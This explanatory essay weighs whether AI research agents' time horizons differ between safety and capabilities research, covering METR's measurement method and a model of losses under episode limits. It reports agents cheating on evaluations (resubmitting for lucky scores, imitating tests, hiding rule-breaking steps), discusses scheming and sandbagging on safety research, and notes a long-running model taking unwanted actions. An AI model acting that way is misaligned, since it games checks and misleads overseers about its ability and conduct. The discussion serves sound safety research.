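# Measuring AI Time Horizons Separately for Safety Research and Capabilities Research

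## Why AI performance on safety and capabilities research might be measured separately

An AI research agent is a language model with software that lets it carry out a research task on its own. It reads papers, writes and runs code, looks at the results and decides what to try next. Such agents can do capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems more capable or cheaper to train and run, or safety research, which aims to reduce the harm AI systems may do. Safety research includes alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, as well as monitoring AI systems for misbehaviour, limiting what they can do, and computer security. The boundary between the fields is imprecise, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably could belong to either.

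A common measure of an AI agent's ability is its time horizon, the length of tasks it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans. It is an open question whether an agent has the same time horizon in safety research as in capabilities research. The answer matters most for proposals to keep AI research agents' runs short.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes five such agents, all running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8, that were set to reduce one fault, such as deception, in a much smaller model. Each agent read a survey of earlier methods and a shared leaderboard, searched the web, ranked a few candidate methods and wrote up its top choice. Once a monitoring model had approved the code, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on a single graphics processor.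 A separate program scored the result, and the agent shared it with the others. The agents repeated this cycle for up to 48 hours.

An episode is one continuous run of an agent on a task, after which the agent keeps no memory or goals of its own. An episode limit caps the amount of work an episode may cover, for example at what a skilled person does in a day. In the set-up of Chen and colleagues, every cycle was a fresh session, so a two-day search consisted of many short episodes. Only a file carried over, in which the agent had noted what it had tried and how it had scored. Such files could allow longer projects to be completed under a limit. They could also weaken the limit, because an agent that writes out its plans for the next session has to some extent extended the episode.

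### Why keep episodes short

The worry behind an episode limit is scheming, in which an AI system behaves well during training and testing because it has hidden aims that it expects to pursue later. In his report *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines an episode as the period of training over which a model's actions have consequences that affect its reward. He argues that whether an episode lasts five minutes or a month, it puts no direct pressure on a model to care about anything after it ends. The reward cannot depend on later events, and a model that gives up reward within the episode for the sake of something later will score worse.

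He still thinks longer episodes somewhat raise the odds of a hidden long-term aim. A model trained on them gets better at reasoning about and predicting distant consequences, so if a long-term aim does arise, the model already has much of what it needs to pursue it. He also has the intuition that a model taught to care about a whole year will more easily come to care about the indefinite future, but he calls this "very hazy" and does not know how to justify it.

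Limiting episode length is a weaker safeguard when graders reward what they expect to happen after the episode ends. For example, a developer might train a model in short episodes and reward it for decisions that look likely to make a company profitable in three years. If the training works, the model ends up with a three-year goal even though no episode lasted longer than an afternoon. Because the developer rewards predicted rather than actual profitability, it is also harder to be sure which long-term goal the model has learned.

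Rohin Shah, who heads work on alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, made a related argument in a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Speaking for himself, he said he expected developers to run reinforcement learning (training by reward) over a week or a month at most. He argued that a model that goes wrong in such training should by default learn to grab whatever reward it can get in that time, and that taking over the world makes sense only for much longer-term aims. He granted that nobody has an argument that rules out short-term deception developing into long-term deception. Both he and Carlsmith are reasoning about incentives, and neither bases the argument on an experiment that varies episode length and looks for hidden aims.

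A simpler reason to keep runs short is that the model has fewer opportunities to misbehave. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks, whose persistence gave it more chances to take unwanted actions. OpenAI paused internal access after seeing failures that its existing tests had missed. It later restored limited access with new tests, further alignment training, monitoring of whole runs and more control for users. It did not list a cap on run length among these remedies. Developers evidently want what long runs can do, and an episode limit would take some of that away.

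Carlsmith thinks much safety research doesn't need AI systems with long-term goals. Systems without such goals could draft papers under close supervision, run short experiments, look for bugs in code or carry out brief security tests. Such systems could also help people reach long-term goals through a series of short steps. He imagines someone who wants to make a billion dollars within a year, legally and ethically, but has no idea how. An AI system suggests one step at a time and pursues only the immediate reward for each suggestion. If the person can recognise a good step but can't think of one, the system's best way to earn reward is to suggest steps that lead to the money.

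Carlsmith lists several ways this approach could fall short. Some tasks may be too hard for people to check even step by step. Developers may not have enough control over a model's goals to keep them short-term, and someone could easily turn a powerful short-range agent into a long-range one. The approach may also fail to compete with agents trained directly on long tasks. Time horizons are relevant to this last concern, which is more serious if the approach hinders safety and capabilities research unequally.

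### Which field would lose more

Suppose a developer adopts an episode limit for all its research agents. If the limit slows safety and capabilities research equally, the developer makes slower progress overall. If it slows safety research more, capabilities advance faster than the work meant to keep them safe, which cancels part of the limit's benefit. If it slows capabilities research more, the limit also gives safety research more time.

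Safety research might lose more because more of it is hard to break into pieces. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that tasks without clear criteria for success are more common in alignment research than in capabilities research. A capabilities researcher trains a model, runs a standard test, adjusts the training and repeats. An alignment researcher cannot safely wait to see whether a deployed model does something terrible, and has to infer the answer from indirect signs. One task the paper singles out is combining many findings into a single estimate of risk when the findings share assumptions and so may all be wrong together.

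They discuss undetected error and make no claim about episode length. But combining evidence suggests how a limit on episode length could hurt research. An agent weighing fifty experiments with overlapping assumptions needs to consider them all at once. If several agents each saw a few experiments and left notes for the next, they could miss the overlaps. Test scores are also easier to hand over than half-formed ideas. However, the position paper *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) disputes the assumption that AI ability is what holds alignment research back. If that is right, weaker agents would slow alignment research less than one might fear, because something else was already limiting it.

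A commenter on Jan Wehner's forecast, *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, takes the opposite view, that capabilities research would lose more. The commenter expects a period in which AI systems do very well on tasks of a few hours but fail on tasks of several months. They think many areas of alignment research could still make progress then, while capabilities research would struggle because it usually requires measuring how capable a model is. Once a model handles most week-long tasks, the obvious way to test an improvement is to set it more week-long tasks and wait. Researchers must then speed up the test or find a quicker substitute. Work on making a fixed model cheaper to run avoids this problem, since the model's abilities stay the same. The commenter later backed away from "task length" as the right name for this, and the argument is as much about slow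 feedback as about long tasks.

Two other features of capabilities research might support the same conclusion, though neither has been shown to. First, the largest training runs take a long time. They don't require an agent to work throughout, however. An agent can start a three-week run and end its episode, and another agent can read the results, so a limit would not obstruct the runs themselves. Second, developers must fit many separate changes into one system, where an idea that worked in a small model may fail alongside the others. A limit would obstruct the long diagnosis needed when the combined system does worse than its parts.

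AI systems may also perform about equally well on safety and capabilities research. In *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, expects the automation of research on safety tests and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) to look broadly like the automation of AI research in general. In the sequence he describes for most kinds of research, agents first manage well-defined projects of 30 minutes, then of four hours, then looser projects of eight hours or more, and finally projects of several months. This similarity is plausible because much of the daily work in both fields is engineering. However, Hobbhahn thinks AI systems will take over a lot of technical work on tests and monitoring before they are of much use in threat modelling, which means working out how an AI system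 might come to do harm.

For his forecast, Wehner gave five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research rough ratings from 1 to 10 on seven factors, combining his own ratings with those of three AI models. On task length, where a higher rating means shorter tasks, the safety areas average 5.5 and the capabilities areas 5.6, but ratings vary far more within each field. In safety, alignment theory gets 2.1 and interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, gets 7.6. In capabilities, improvements to pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) get 3.1, and the software that turns a model into an agent gets 7.5. Wehner predicts that AI will speed up most capabilities research first, but for reasons other than task length, above all the quality of feedback, which averages 3.4 for safety and 7.5 for capabilities.

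These are the impressions of one person and three chatbots after about a week's work, and Wehner asks readers to take his conclusions lightly. Even accurate ratings would not show whether AI time horizons differ between the two areas, because they describe how long the tasks are rather than how long a task an agent can complete. Agents could complete the longer tasks in only one area even if both areas had tasks of the same lengths.

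### Kinds of research found in both fields

Some of this disagreement arises because people have different work in mind when they say "safety research". In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, part of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith sorts research by how people judge whether it is any good. Some work aims to raise a number. Some is ordinary empirical science, in which researchers run experiments, argue over what the results mean and test the rival readings with more experiments. The remainder is conceptual research, where people have little to go on except thinking and arguing. Each occurs in both fields:

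| Kind of work | Example from capabilities research | Example from safety research |
|---|---|---|
| Raising a number | Reducing a model's error in predicting internet text | Reducing how often a model flatters its users |
| Empirical science | Finding out why a change in training helped, and choosing the next experiment | Giving a model a known fault on purpose and studying what brings it out |
| Conceptual research | Drawing up an overall plan for building human-level AI | Proposing a way to supervise AI systems before anyone can test it |

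The plan for building human-level AI comes from Carlsmith's discussion of AI advisers that tell people what they want to hear, but it fits his description of conceptual work. He thinks capabilities research benefits a lot from having metrics to improve, and he worries most about conceptual alignment research because people have a poor record of settling conceptual questions. But he regards much alignment research as ordinary science, about as hard to judge as physics or biology, and plausibly as hard as some capabilities research. He is also unsure that conceptual work will be the last kind AI can automate, because current models already seem to him decent at philosophy and conceptual work doesn't require waiting for experiments to finish.

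Chen and colleagues' agents show how far safety work can move towards the top row. For each of ten faults, the researchers combined several public tests into one score, which the agents tried to raise. Success at this reveals little about how well the same agents would invent a new approach to alignment. If a study compared score-raising tasks in capabilities with conceptual tasks in safety, it would find a gap that might be due entirely to the difference in task type. A fair comparison would use the same kind of task in both fields. How much each field would lose under an episode limit also depends on how much of its work is of each kind and how long the tasks are.

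### Research ability and safe behaviour

Testing whether a model can do safety research is different from testing whether the model itself behaves safely. The two are easy to confuse because safety research can be scored with tests of safe behaviour. In the study by Chen and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 was the researcher trying to improve the small model's behaviour. A high score on the deception tests meant that the small model had become more honest and, by extension, that Claude had found a good method, but it did not measure Claude's own honesty.

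Chen and colleagues examined the agents' conduct separately. They monitored 1,601 runs and excluded the 2.4% in which they detected cheating. Some agents resubmitted the same method to try to get a better score through random variation. Others built training data to imitate the test, or hid a step that broke the rules. A model can evidently do productive alignment research while occasionally cheating, and one that follows the rules carefully might still have no good research ideas.

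Bad conduct can still distort a measurement of ability. Carlsmith points out that a scheming model might deliberately do worse research than it could, which researchers call sandbagging. A low score would then reflect unwillingness. A model with hidden aims would have more reason to sandbag on research that might expose those aims than on research that makes its successors more powerful, so sandbagging could be mistaken for a shorter time horizon in safety research.

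## How a time horizon is calculated

METR, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley that tests what AI systems can do, developed the time horizon. Most benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) cover a narrow band of difficulty. Models fail nearly all of the tasks at first and pass nearly all of them a few years later, so a single benchmark can't show progress over a long period. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) rates each task by how long it takes a person, which puts weak and strong models on one scale. On that scale, GPT-2 (2019) has a time horizon of two seconds and o3 (2025) has one of 110 minutes.

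METR first chooses tasks, each with written instructions, any files needed and a scoring program. The shortest tasks take seconds. In one of these, the task is to pick out the shell script (a file of commands) from four file names. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. The goal of one eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies 30 times faster. METR groups similar tasks into families and gives each task in a family of n a weight of 1/√n, so that twenty variants of one puzzle don't dominate the result.

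METR then pays skilled people, whom it calls baseliners, to attempt the tasks against the clock. These timed attempts are the human baselines. A task's length is the typical time of its successful baselines. An AI agent then attempts the same tasks with the same tools, about eight times each in the 2025 paper and six times each more recently. METR scores each run as a pass or a fail. Where the scoring program gives a number on a scale, METR sets a pass mark meant to represent human performance.

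The last steps are to fit a curve to the agent's results and read the horizon off it. The curve has the formula

p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · log₂(h / t)))

Here t is the time a task takes a human, and p(t) is the predicted chance that the agent completes a task of that length. The two unknowns are h, the agent's 50% time horizon, and β, the slope. The term log₂(h / t) is the number of times t must double to reach h. When t equals h, this term is zero, so p(t) is one half for any slope. Each doubling of task length divides the agent's odds of success (the chance of success over the chance of failure) by exp(β).

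METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports an average β of roughly 0.6 on the original tasks, so each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by a factor of 1.8. With a β of 0.25, the factor is only 1.28. If more than half the models tested on a benchmark have a β below 0.25, METR considers the link between length and success too weak for a horizon to mean much. Some METR publications use natural logarithms in the formula, which makes the same slope look 1.44 times as large.

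### A worked example

Suppose an agent makes 20 runs at each of five task lengths, with these invented results:

| Human time | Success rate | Odds of success | Logarithm of the odds | Success rate on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 80% | 4.00 | 1.39 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 65% | 1.86 | 0.62 | 68% |
| 2 hours | 55% | 1.22 | 0.20 | 52% |
| 4 hours | 40% | 0.67 | −0.41 | 37% |
| 8 hours | 20% | 0.25 | −1.39 | 23% |

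Taking the natural logarithm of the odds of success turns the curve into a straight line that drops by β with each doubling of task length. From 30 minutes to 8 hours, task length doubles four times and the logarithm falls by 2.77, or about 0.69 per doubling. A least-squares line fitted to all five points falls by 0.66 per doubling and crosses zero, where success and failure are equally likely, at about 2 hours 11 minutes.

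METR uses a slightly different method, maximum likelihood, which finds the values of h and β that make the observed passes and fails most probable. For this table, it gives a β of about 0.65 and an h of about 2 hours 13 minutes. The last column shows the success rates predicted by these values.

METR estimates uncertainty by randomly resampling task families, tasks and runs from its data thousands of times and refitting the curve each time. The resulting ranges are wide. In a January 2026 METR note on the metric's limitations, Thomas Kwa gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. He wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

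The curve is a convenient summary but does not explain why agents fail. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted both the curve and an alternative formula, in which success decays exponentially with human time, to mathematical programming puzzles. Both formulas ranked the AI models in much the same order and gave similar horizons.

### Why the 80% horizon is much shorter

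An 80% success rate means odds of four to one, while a 50% rate means even odds. To find the 80% horizon, one therefore shortens the task until the odds have quadrupled. This takes 1.39/β halvings, where 1.39 is the natural logarithm of 4:

80% horizon = h · 2^(−1.39/β)

In the worked example, the 80% horizon is 2.1 halvings below the 50% horizon, or about 30 minutes compared with 2 hours 13 minutes. With METR's average slope of 0.6, the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, which is consistent with Kwa and colleagues' finding that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter. The gap is wider when the curve is flatter. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes.

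The 50% and 80% horizons are calculated from the same two fitted numbers, so the 80% figure is not a separate measurement. In a March 2026 note for METR on modelling choices, Alexander Barry altered Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this only improved its record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. The formula predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so a few failures there flatten the whole curve, which then predicts more success on long tasks.

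METR had also mistakenly made its curves too flat by including a term in the fitting procedure that penalised steep slopes. It removed the term in March 2026, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

In a comparison of safety and capabilities research, the field with the longer 50% horizon could have the shorter 80% horizon. For example, an agent with a 50% horizon of four hours and a slope of 0.4 in one field would have an 80% horizon of 22 minutes there. If it had a 50% horizon of two hours and a slope of 0.8 in the other field, its 80% horizon would be 36 minutes. A study would therefore need to report the slopes as well as the horizons.

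### What human time includes

METR's baseliners are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. Most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They earn bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than other baseliners. METR researcher David Rein said on the AXRP podcast (*David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, 2026) that timing random people off the street would not be very useful, because they don't do this sort of work.

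The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that timing only qualified people hides some of the difficulty. Someone who knows how to solve a simple differential equation may do it as quickly as other people multiply two two-digit numbers by hand, yet the equation seems harder. Rein replied that METR wants to leave expertise out. Models can already answer questions that very few people can answer, but they still fail at mundane jobs with many steps. He suspects that task length is closer to the number of actions a task requires, though he called this an open question. Two research tasks can therefore have the same length even if one demands a much rarer skill. This could affect a comparison of safety and capabilities research if one depends more on rare skills than the other.

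Baseliners also come to each task without background knowledge of the project. Kwa and colleagues compared times on a handful of real tasks from METR's own software and found that the people who maintained the code were 5 to 18 times as fast as outside contractors. One fix took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. AI agents' success rates fit the contractors' times much better than the maintainers'. A two-hour task is thus roughly what a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. If the safety baselines came from researchers working on familiar problems and the capabilities baselines came from contractors, an agent's horizon in safety research could look several times shorter for that reason alone.

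When several people complete a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times, which keeps one very slow person from dominating the figure. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. Kwa estimates that ordinary averages would make the times about 25% longer.

METR leaves failed human attempts out of the calculation. On tasks of a minute or more, 286 of 558 attempts in the 2025 data succeeded. Kwa and colleagues say they dropped the rest because they had too few attempts to work out how a person's chance of success grows with time. Many people also seemed to fail for reasons that don't apply to an AI agent, such as getting bored, or giving up early because the pay scheme rewarded moving on to another task.

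But some people presumably failed because the task was hard, and leaving them out makes the task look shorter than it is. The problem is worst for long tasks, where often fewer than half the attempts succeed. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that accounting for failures raises models' horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A bias that affects all models alike has little effect on a trend over time, but it would distort a comparison of two fields if people failed more often in one of them.

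METR had no usable timings for 21 tasks in the 2025 suite, so its researchers estimated the lengths. Barry later compared estimates with timings on tasks that had both. He found that 80% of estimates fell within a factor of four of the true length, while 80% of single timed attempts fell within a factor of three. Errors of this size inflate the horizons of the strongest models, because the tasks with the longest ratings will include many whose ratings are too high. Barry's rough correction would lower Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 25–40%, but he stressed that he was very unsure of it.

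### The 2025 tasks and the 2026 revision

The 2025 suite had 170 tasks from three sources. 97 came from METR's HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), which covers software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning tasks that take people from one minute to 30 hours. Seven came from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. METR counted each of these as eight hours long, because the baseliners had eight hours to score as high as they could. The other 66 were new tasks of 1 to 30 seconds, which METR wrote because GPT-2 and GPT-3 could do almost nothing longer. METR staff timed these with a web application, since the usual set-up can add tens of seconds.

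By the end of 2025, the suite had too few tasks that the best models couldn't do. METR released a revised version, Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026. It added 73 tasks from HCAST that had since passed its quality checks, removed 15 and changed 53. Most of the tasks it removed or changed had confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or loopholes that let an agent score well without doing the work. The revised suite has 228 tasks, including 31 of eight hours or more, up from 14. METR also moved its tests from its own software to Inspect, a widely used platform from the UK AI Security Institute, which made little difference to the estimates.

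Adding more long tasks narrowed the confidence intervals. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper limit fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. However, METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks and estimated how long the others would take them.

The revision also shows how much a horizon depends on the choice of tasks. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while the horizon of a November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. For models released since 2023, the doubling time of horizons fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that the two versions share 155 tasks, so they are not independent replications. Horizons measured on two suites with no shared tasks could differ by more, even if both suites covered the same field. A 50%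 gap between horizons on a safety suite and a capabilities suite would therefore be weak evidence of a real difference between the fields.

A few tasks can change a time horizon considerably. When Barry dropped the 34 tasks that METR had made public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 12 hours to about 7. Almost all of the drop came from removing the RE-Bench tasks, on which the model had done unusually well. Barry found no sign that it had memorised the answers and noted that it seems particularly good at optimisation tasks.

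METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the revised suite as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models passed almost every task in it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and that in November 2026 it added much longer and more open-ended tasks.

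### Equal ratios are not equal gains

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount, so going from two minutes to four should add as much difficulty as going from two hours to four. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) and refitted the results of 26 AIs on the 228 tasks.

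The first model replaces log₂(t) with a spline, a smooth curve made of several joined pieces. This spline can rise steeply in some places and barely at all in others, but it can't fall. All 26 AIs share the same curve.

The second model adds item-response theory, a branch of statistics that examiners use to estimate how hard a question is from who gets it right. Each task i has a difficulty θᵢ, and each AI j has an ability αⱼ. The logarithm of the AI's odds of success is αⱼ − βθᵢ. The spline gives the average difficulty of tasks of a given length, and individual tasks and task families can be harder or easier than that average.

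Nguyen and Fithian found that a task's difficulty for an AI rises fairly steadily with the time it takes a human over most of the range, but hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. A typical 25-minute task was barely harder than a typical 3-minute one. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

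Part of the reason may be how baseliners spend their time. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, baseliners spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. That time counts towards the task's length but has little to do with its difficulty.

To check that the more flexible curves weren't fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly held back a fifth of the task families and predicted the results on them from the rest. Both of their models had better average scores than the straight-line version on all 12 measures they tried. Much of the improvement came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, such as those of the GPT-4 era. For the strongest AIs, the three versions gave nearly the same curve, so the flat stretch barely changes recent estimates. But the suite has no tasks longer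 than 30 hours, and difficulty may not keep rising at a steady rate beyond that point.

They also found that METR's published horizons match their own estimates of model ability almost exactly once both are on the same scale. The published horizons may therefore measure a model's overall ability well, even where the number of minutes is misleading.

The ratio between an agent's horizons in two fields can therefore exaggerate or hide a difference in ability. An agent might have a horizon of 4 minutes in safety research and 15 minutes in capabilities research, almost a fourfold gap. If difficulty barely rose between those lengths in both fields, as is the case in METR's tasks, the agent would be nearly as good at one as at the other. The same ratio between one hour and four hours would reflect a much larger difference.

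Horizons are also unstable where the curve is flat. With METR's usual slope of 0.6, raising an agent's success rate at a given task length from 50% to 55% lengthens its horizon by about a quarter. With a slope of 0.1, the same increase would quadruple it. A slightly better prompt or a more lenient grader could therefore produce a fourfold difference in horizon.

Nguyen and Fithian's curve describes METR's software tasks. The curve for a set of safety research tasks could be flat over a different range of task lengths, or steeper throughout. A study would need to plot difficulty against human time for each field before interpreting the ratio of their horizons. It could also compare the two fields' success rates on tasks of the same length, for example at one hour and at eight, which avoids turning a small difference in success into a large difference in hours.

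### What a time horizon does not mean

A two-hour horizon means the work would take a person two hours, not that the agent works for two hours. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which collects METR's current estimates, reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A rule that stops an agent after eight hours by the clock would therefore allow much more work than a rule that limits it to what a person does in eight hours.

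An agent also fails at some tasks shorter than its horizon, and its chance of success varies among tasks as long as its horizon. METR found that GPT-5, which then had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks lasting 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian saw the same pattern across all 26 AIs. An AI's repeated runs at a task either all passed or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the runs were independent. Something other than length evidently decides much of the outcome, so an agent with a two-hour horizon in safety research might be reliable at one kind of two-hour task and useless at another.

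Some tasks shorter than the horizon are also unsafe to hand over. Kwa notes that some tasks are worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, because mistakes are serious or hard to spot. METR can't measure a 99% horizon with its current tasks. Kwa estimates that measuring one would take around 300 highly varied tasks at each length and almost no scoring errors.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most research. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as unclear feedback, novelty or a limited resource that the agent could waste. The average task had 3.2 of these features and none had more than 8, whereas writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15. Among tasks of equal length, the success rate was about 8 percentage points lower for each additional feature. This figure may overstate the effect, since the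 researchers chose features that they expected to be hard for current models. Even so, an agent's time horizon on open-ended research in either field is probably shorter than its headline figure.

METR counts work as one long task only if it would be hard to split into independent pieces. Solving a thousand one-hour maths problems is a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

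## What a difference in horizons would say about short episodes

Suppose a study found that an agent has a horizon of two hours in one field and eight hours in the other. These horizons alone wouldn't show which field a two-hour episode limit would harm more. The limit takes away only work that the agent would otherwise have completed. The agent would likely complete a larger share of long tasks in the field with the eight-hour horizon, but the amount of work lost also depends on how many long tasks each field has.

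The loss from an episode limit T is the share of the work an agent would have completed without the limit that lies in tasks longer than T:

loss(T) = [sum of w(t) · p(t) over tasks longer than T] / [sum of w(t) · p(t) over all tasks]

Here w(t) is the share of the field's working hours spent on tasks of length t, and these shares together make up the field's task-length mix. As before, p(t) is the agent's success rate on tasks of that length. Both t and T are in human time, not the agent's running time. Failed tasks count for nothing, and for now we assume that long tasks can't be split.

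### Two invented fields

All the numbers in this example are invented, apart from the slope of 0.6, which is METR's average. Tasks take 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 hours, and each length accounts for a fifth of the working hours in both fields. The agent has a 2-hour horizon in the weaker field and an 8-hour horizon in the stronger one. Its success rates are then:

| Task length | Weaker field | Stronger field |
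|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 65% | 86% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 77% |
| 4 hours | 35% | 65% |
| 8 hours | 23% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 14% | 35% |

With no limit, the agent completes 37.5% of the weaker field's work, which is the average of the first column of percentages. A two-hour limit removes the last three rows and leaves 22.9%, so the weaker field loses 39% of the work the agent would have completed. The stronger field drops from 62.5% to 32.5%, a loss of 48%.

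The field where AI is weaker loses less from a ban on long tasks, because the agent would have failed most of them anyway. This holds for any pair of horizons, as long as the two fields have the same slope and the same mix of tasks.

Now suppose the weaker field has more long tasks, so that the five lengths make up 10, 10, 20, 30 and 30% of its working hours. The order reverses:

| Field | Work completed without a limit | Work completed with a 2-hour limit | Loss |
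|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker, equal mix | 37.5% | 22.9% | 39% |
| Stronger, equal mix | 62.5% | 32.5% | 48% |
| Weaker, more long tasks | 29.7% | 11.5% | 61% |

The share of work the agent completes still falls more in the stronger field, by 30 percentage points against 18. But the change in the balance between the fields depends on the proportional loss. The agent's share in the weaker field is 48% of its share in the stronger field before the limit and 35% afterwards.

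The result depends on measuring the mix in hours rather than tasks. With equal hours at each length, a field has sixteen 1-hour tasks for every 16-hour task. If it instead had equal numbers of tasks at each length, 16-hour tasks would make up over half its hours, and the weaker field would lose 77%.

The slope can also reverse which field loses more to the limit. If the weaker field kept the equal mix and its 2-hour horizon but had a slope of 0.25, success would fall more slowly as tasks got longer. The agent would then complete more of the long tasks, and the field would lose 52% to the limit, slightly more than the stronger field's 48%.

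A plausible error in the horizon changes the loss less than the change of mix did. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the choice of tasks often leaves a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in each direction. If the weaker field's true horizon were one hour or four hours, its loss under the equal mix would be 35% or 43%, respectively. The change of mix moved the loss by 22 percentage points.

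Horizons also matter less as they get longer. If the agent succeeded at everything, the loss would equal the share of working hours in tasks above the limit, which is 60% for the equal mix and 80% for the longer one. Multiplying both horizons by sixteen, to 32 and 128 hours, gives losses of 55% and 58% under the equal mix. So if agents become good at long tasks in both fields, any remaining gap between the two horizons will be little help in predicting which field a short limit would hurt more.

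### When agents can split long tasks

Under a limit, a developer would try to spread a long task over several episodes. Suppose agents can split a share d of the long work this way, and that handovers take up a share c of the time in each episode. Suppose also that a split task succeeds as often as it would have done whole. The agents then recover d(1 − c) of the work they would have lost:

loss with splitting = loss(T) · (1 − d(1 − c))

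Suppose the weaker field loses 61%, the stronger field loses 48%, and handovers take a fifth of the time. If agents can't split any of the stronger field's long work, the two losses become equal once agents can split about 27% of the weaker field's long work. If agents can split half of the stronger field's long work, its loss falls to 29%, and they would need to split about two-thirds of the weaker field's long work to bring its loss down to the same level.

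If agents split the same share of the work in both fields, the weaker field still loses more. With half the work split in each, the gap is smaller, but the weaker field loses 37% and the other 29%, or 1.3 times as much. The gap closes only if agents can split everything and handovers add no overhead. If the work that is hard to split is concentrated in the weaker field, the gap widens instead.

Handovers take up a larger share of shorter episodes, because the next worker has to spend time reading what came before. A 24-minute handover takes a fifth of a two-hour episode but four-fifths of a half-hour one. *Solving math problems by relay* describes an extreme case, an experiment that the research organisation Ought ran with people in 2018. Each player worked on a programming problem for ten minutes and then passed notes and code to someone who hadn't seen it. The players solved some problems,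 but less efficiently than one person working alone.

One player recalled opening a ten-page document of earlier attempts with no clear next step, and sometimes spending the whole ten minutes reading. The work went better when the previous player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. The player found it hard to set up such jobs for debugging, which often requires understanding both the problem and the code. People read much more slowly than language models, so their handover times don't apply to models, but models might also have difficulty finding self-contained pieces of work.

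Splitting a task could raise or lower the success rate, rather than leave it unchanged as assumed. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, model a task as a chain of steps in which an agent makes more mistakes as the text it has to keep in view grows. A fresh agent starts with less text but has only a summary of the earlier work, and whatever the summary leaves out makes it more likely to fail. They call this extra risk the handoff tax. Splitting raises the success rate when starting fresh reduces the risk of failure by more than the handoff tax adds.

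If an agent's accuracy doesn't decline as its text grows, handoffs in the model only do harm. If accuracy declines steadily, the best number of steps per agent in a long task is proportional to the square root of the handoff tax, the loss from each handoff. With illustrative figures for checking a ledger, the best number is four or five transactions per agent.

Anchan and Sen tested the model on a real ledger task with gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model. They used runs by single agents and runs with a handover to predict that a chain of agents handling five transactions each would beat a single agent on ledgers longer than about ten transactions. The chain did win at 20, 50 and 100 transactions, though they tested nothing shorter than 20. On a task like this, an episode limit would not disadvantage a developer, who would want to split the work anyway.

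Some research work is of this kind, such as running the same test on many models, but other work depends on details learned much earlier. *Harness as a Language* (2026) uses a benchmark that simulates a student's academic year in 1,284 consecutive tasks. Of the 939 graded tasks, 207 require the agent to recall something it learned more than 50 tasks earlier. Condensed notes would lose such details, and nobody can tell in advance which ones a later task will need. Passing everything on is possible, but separate agents then have to take in much of the same information again, as *Subagents vs Agent Skills* (2026) points out.

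Both fields have work like this. Safety researchers weigh experiments that share assumptions, and capabilities researchers diagnose combinations of changes. Which field has more of it is a question about d, and we can't answer it with a horizon measured on whole tasks.

### What a study would need to measure

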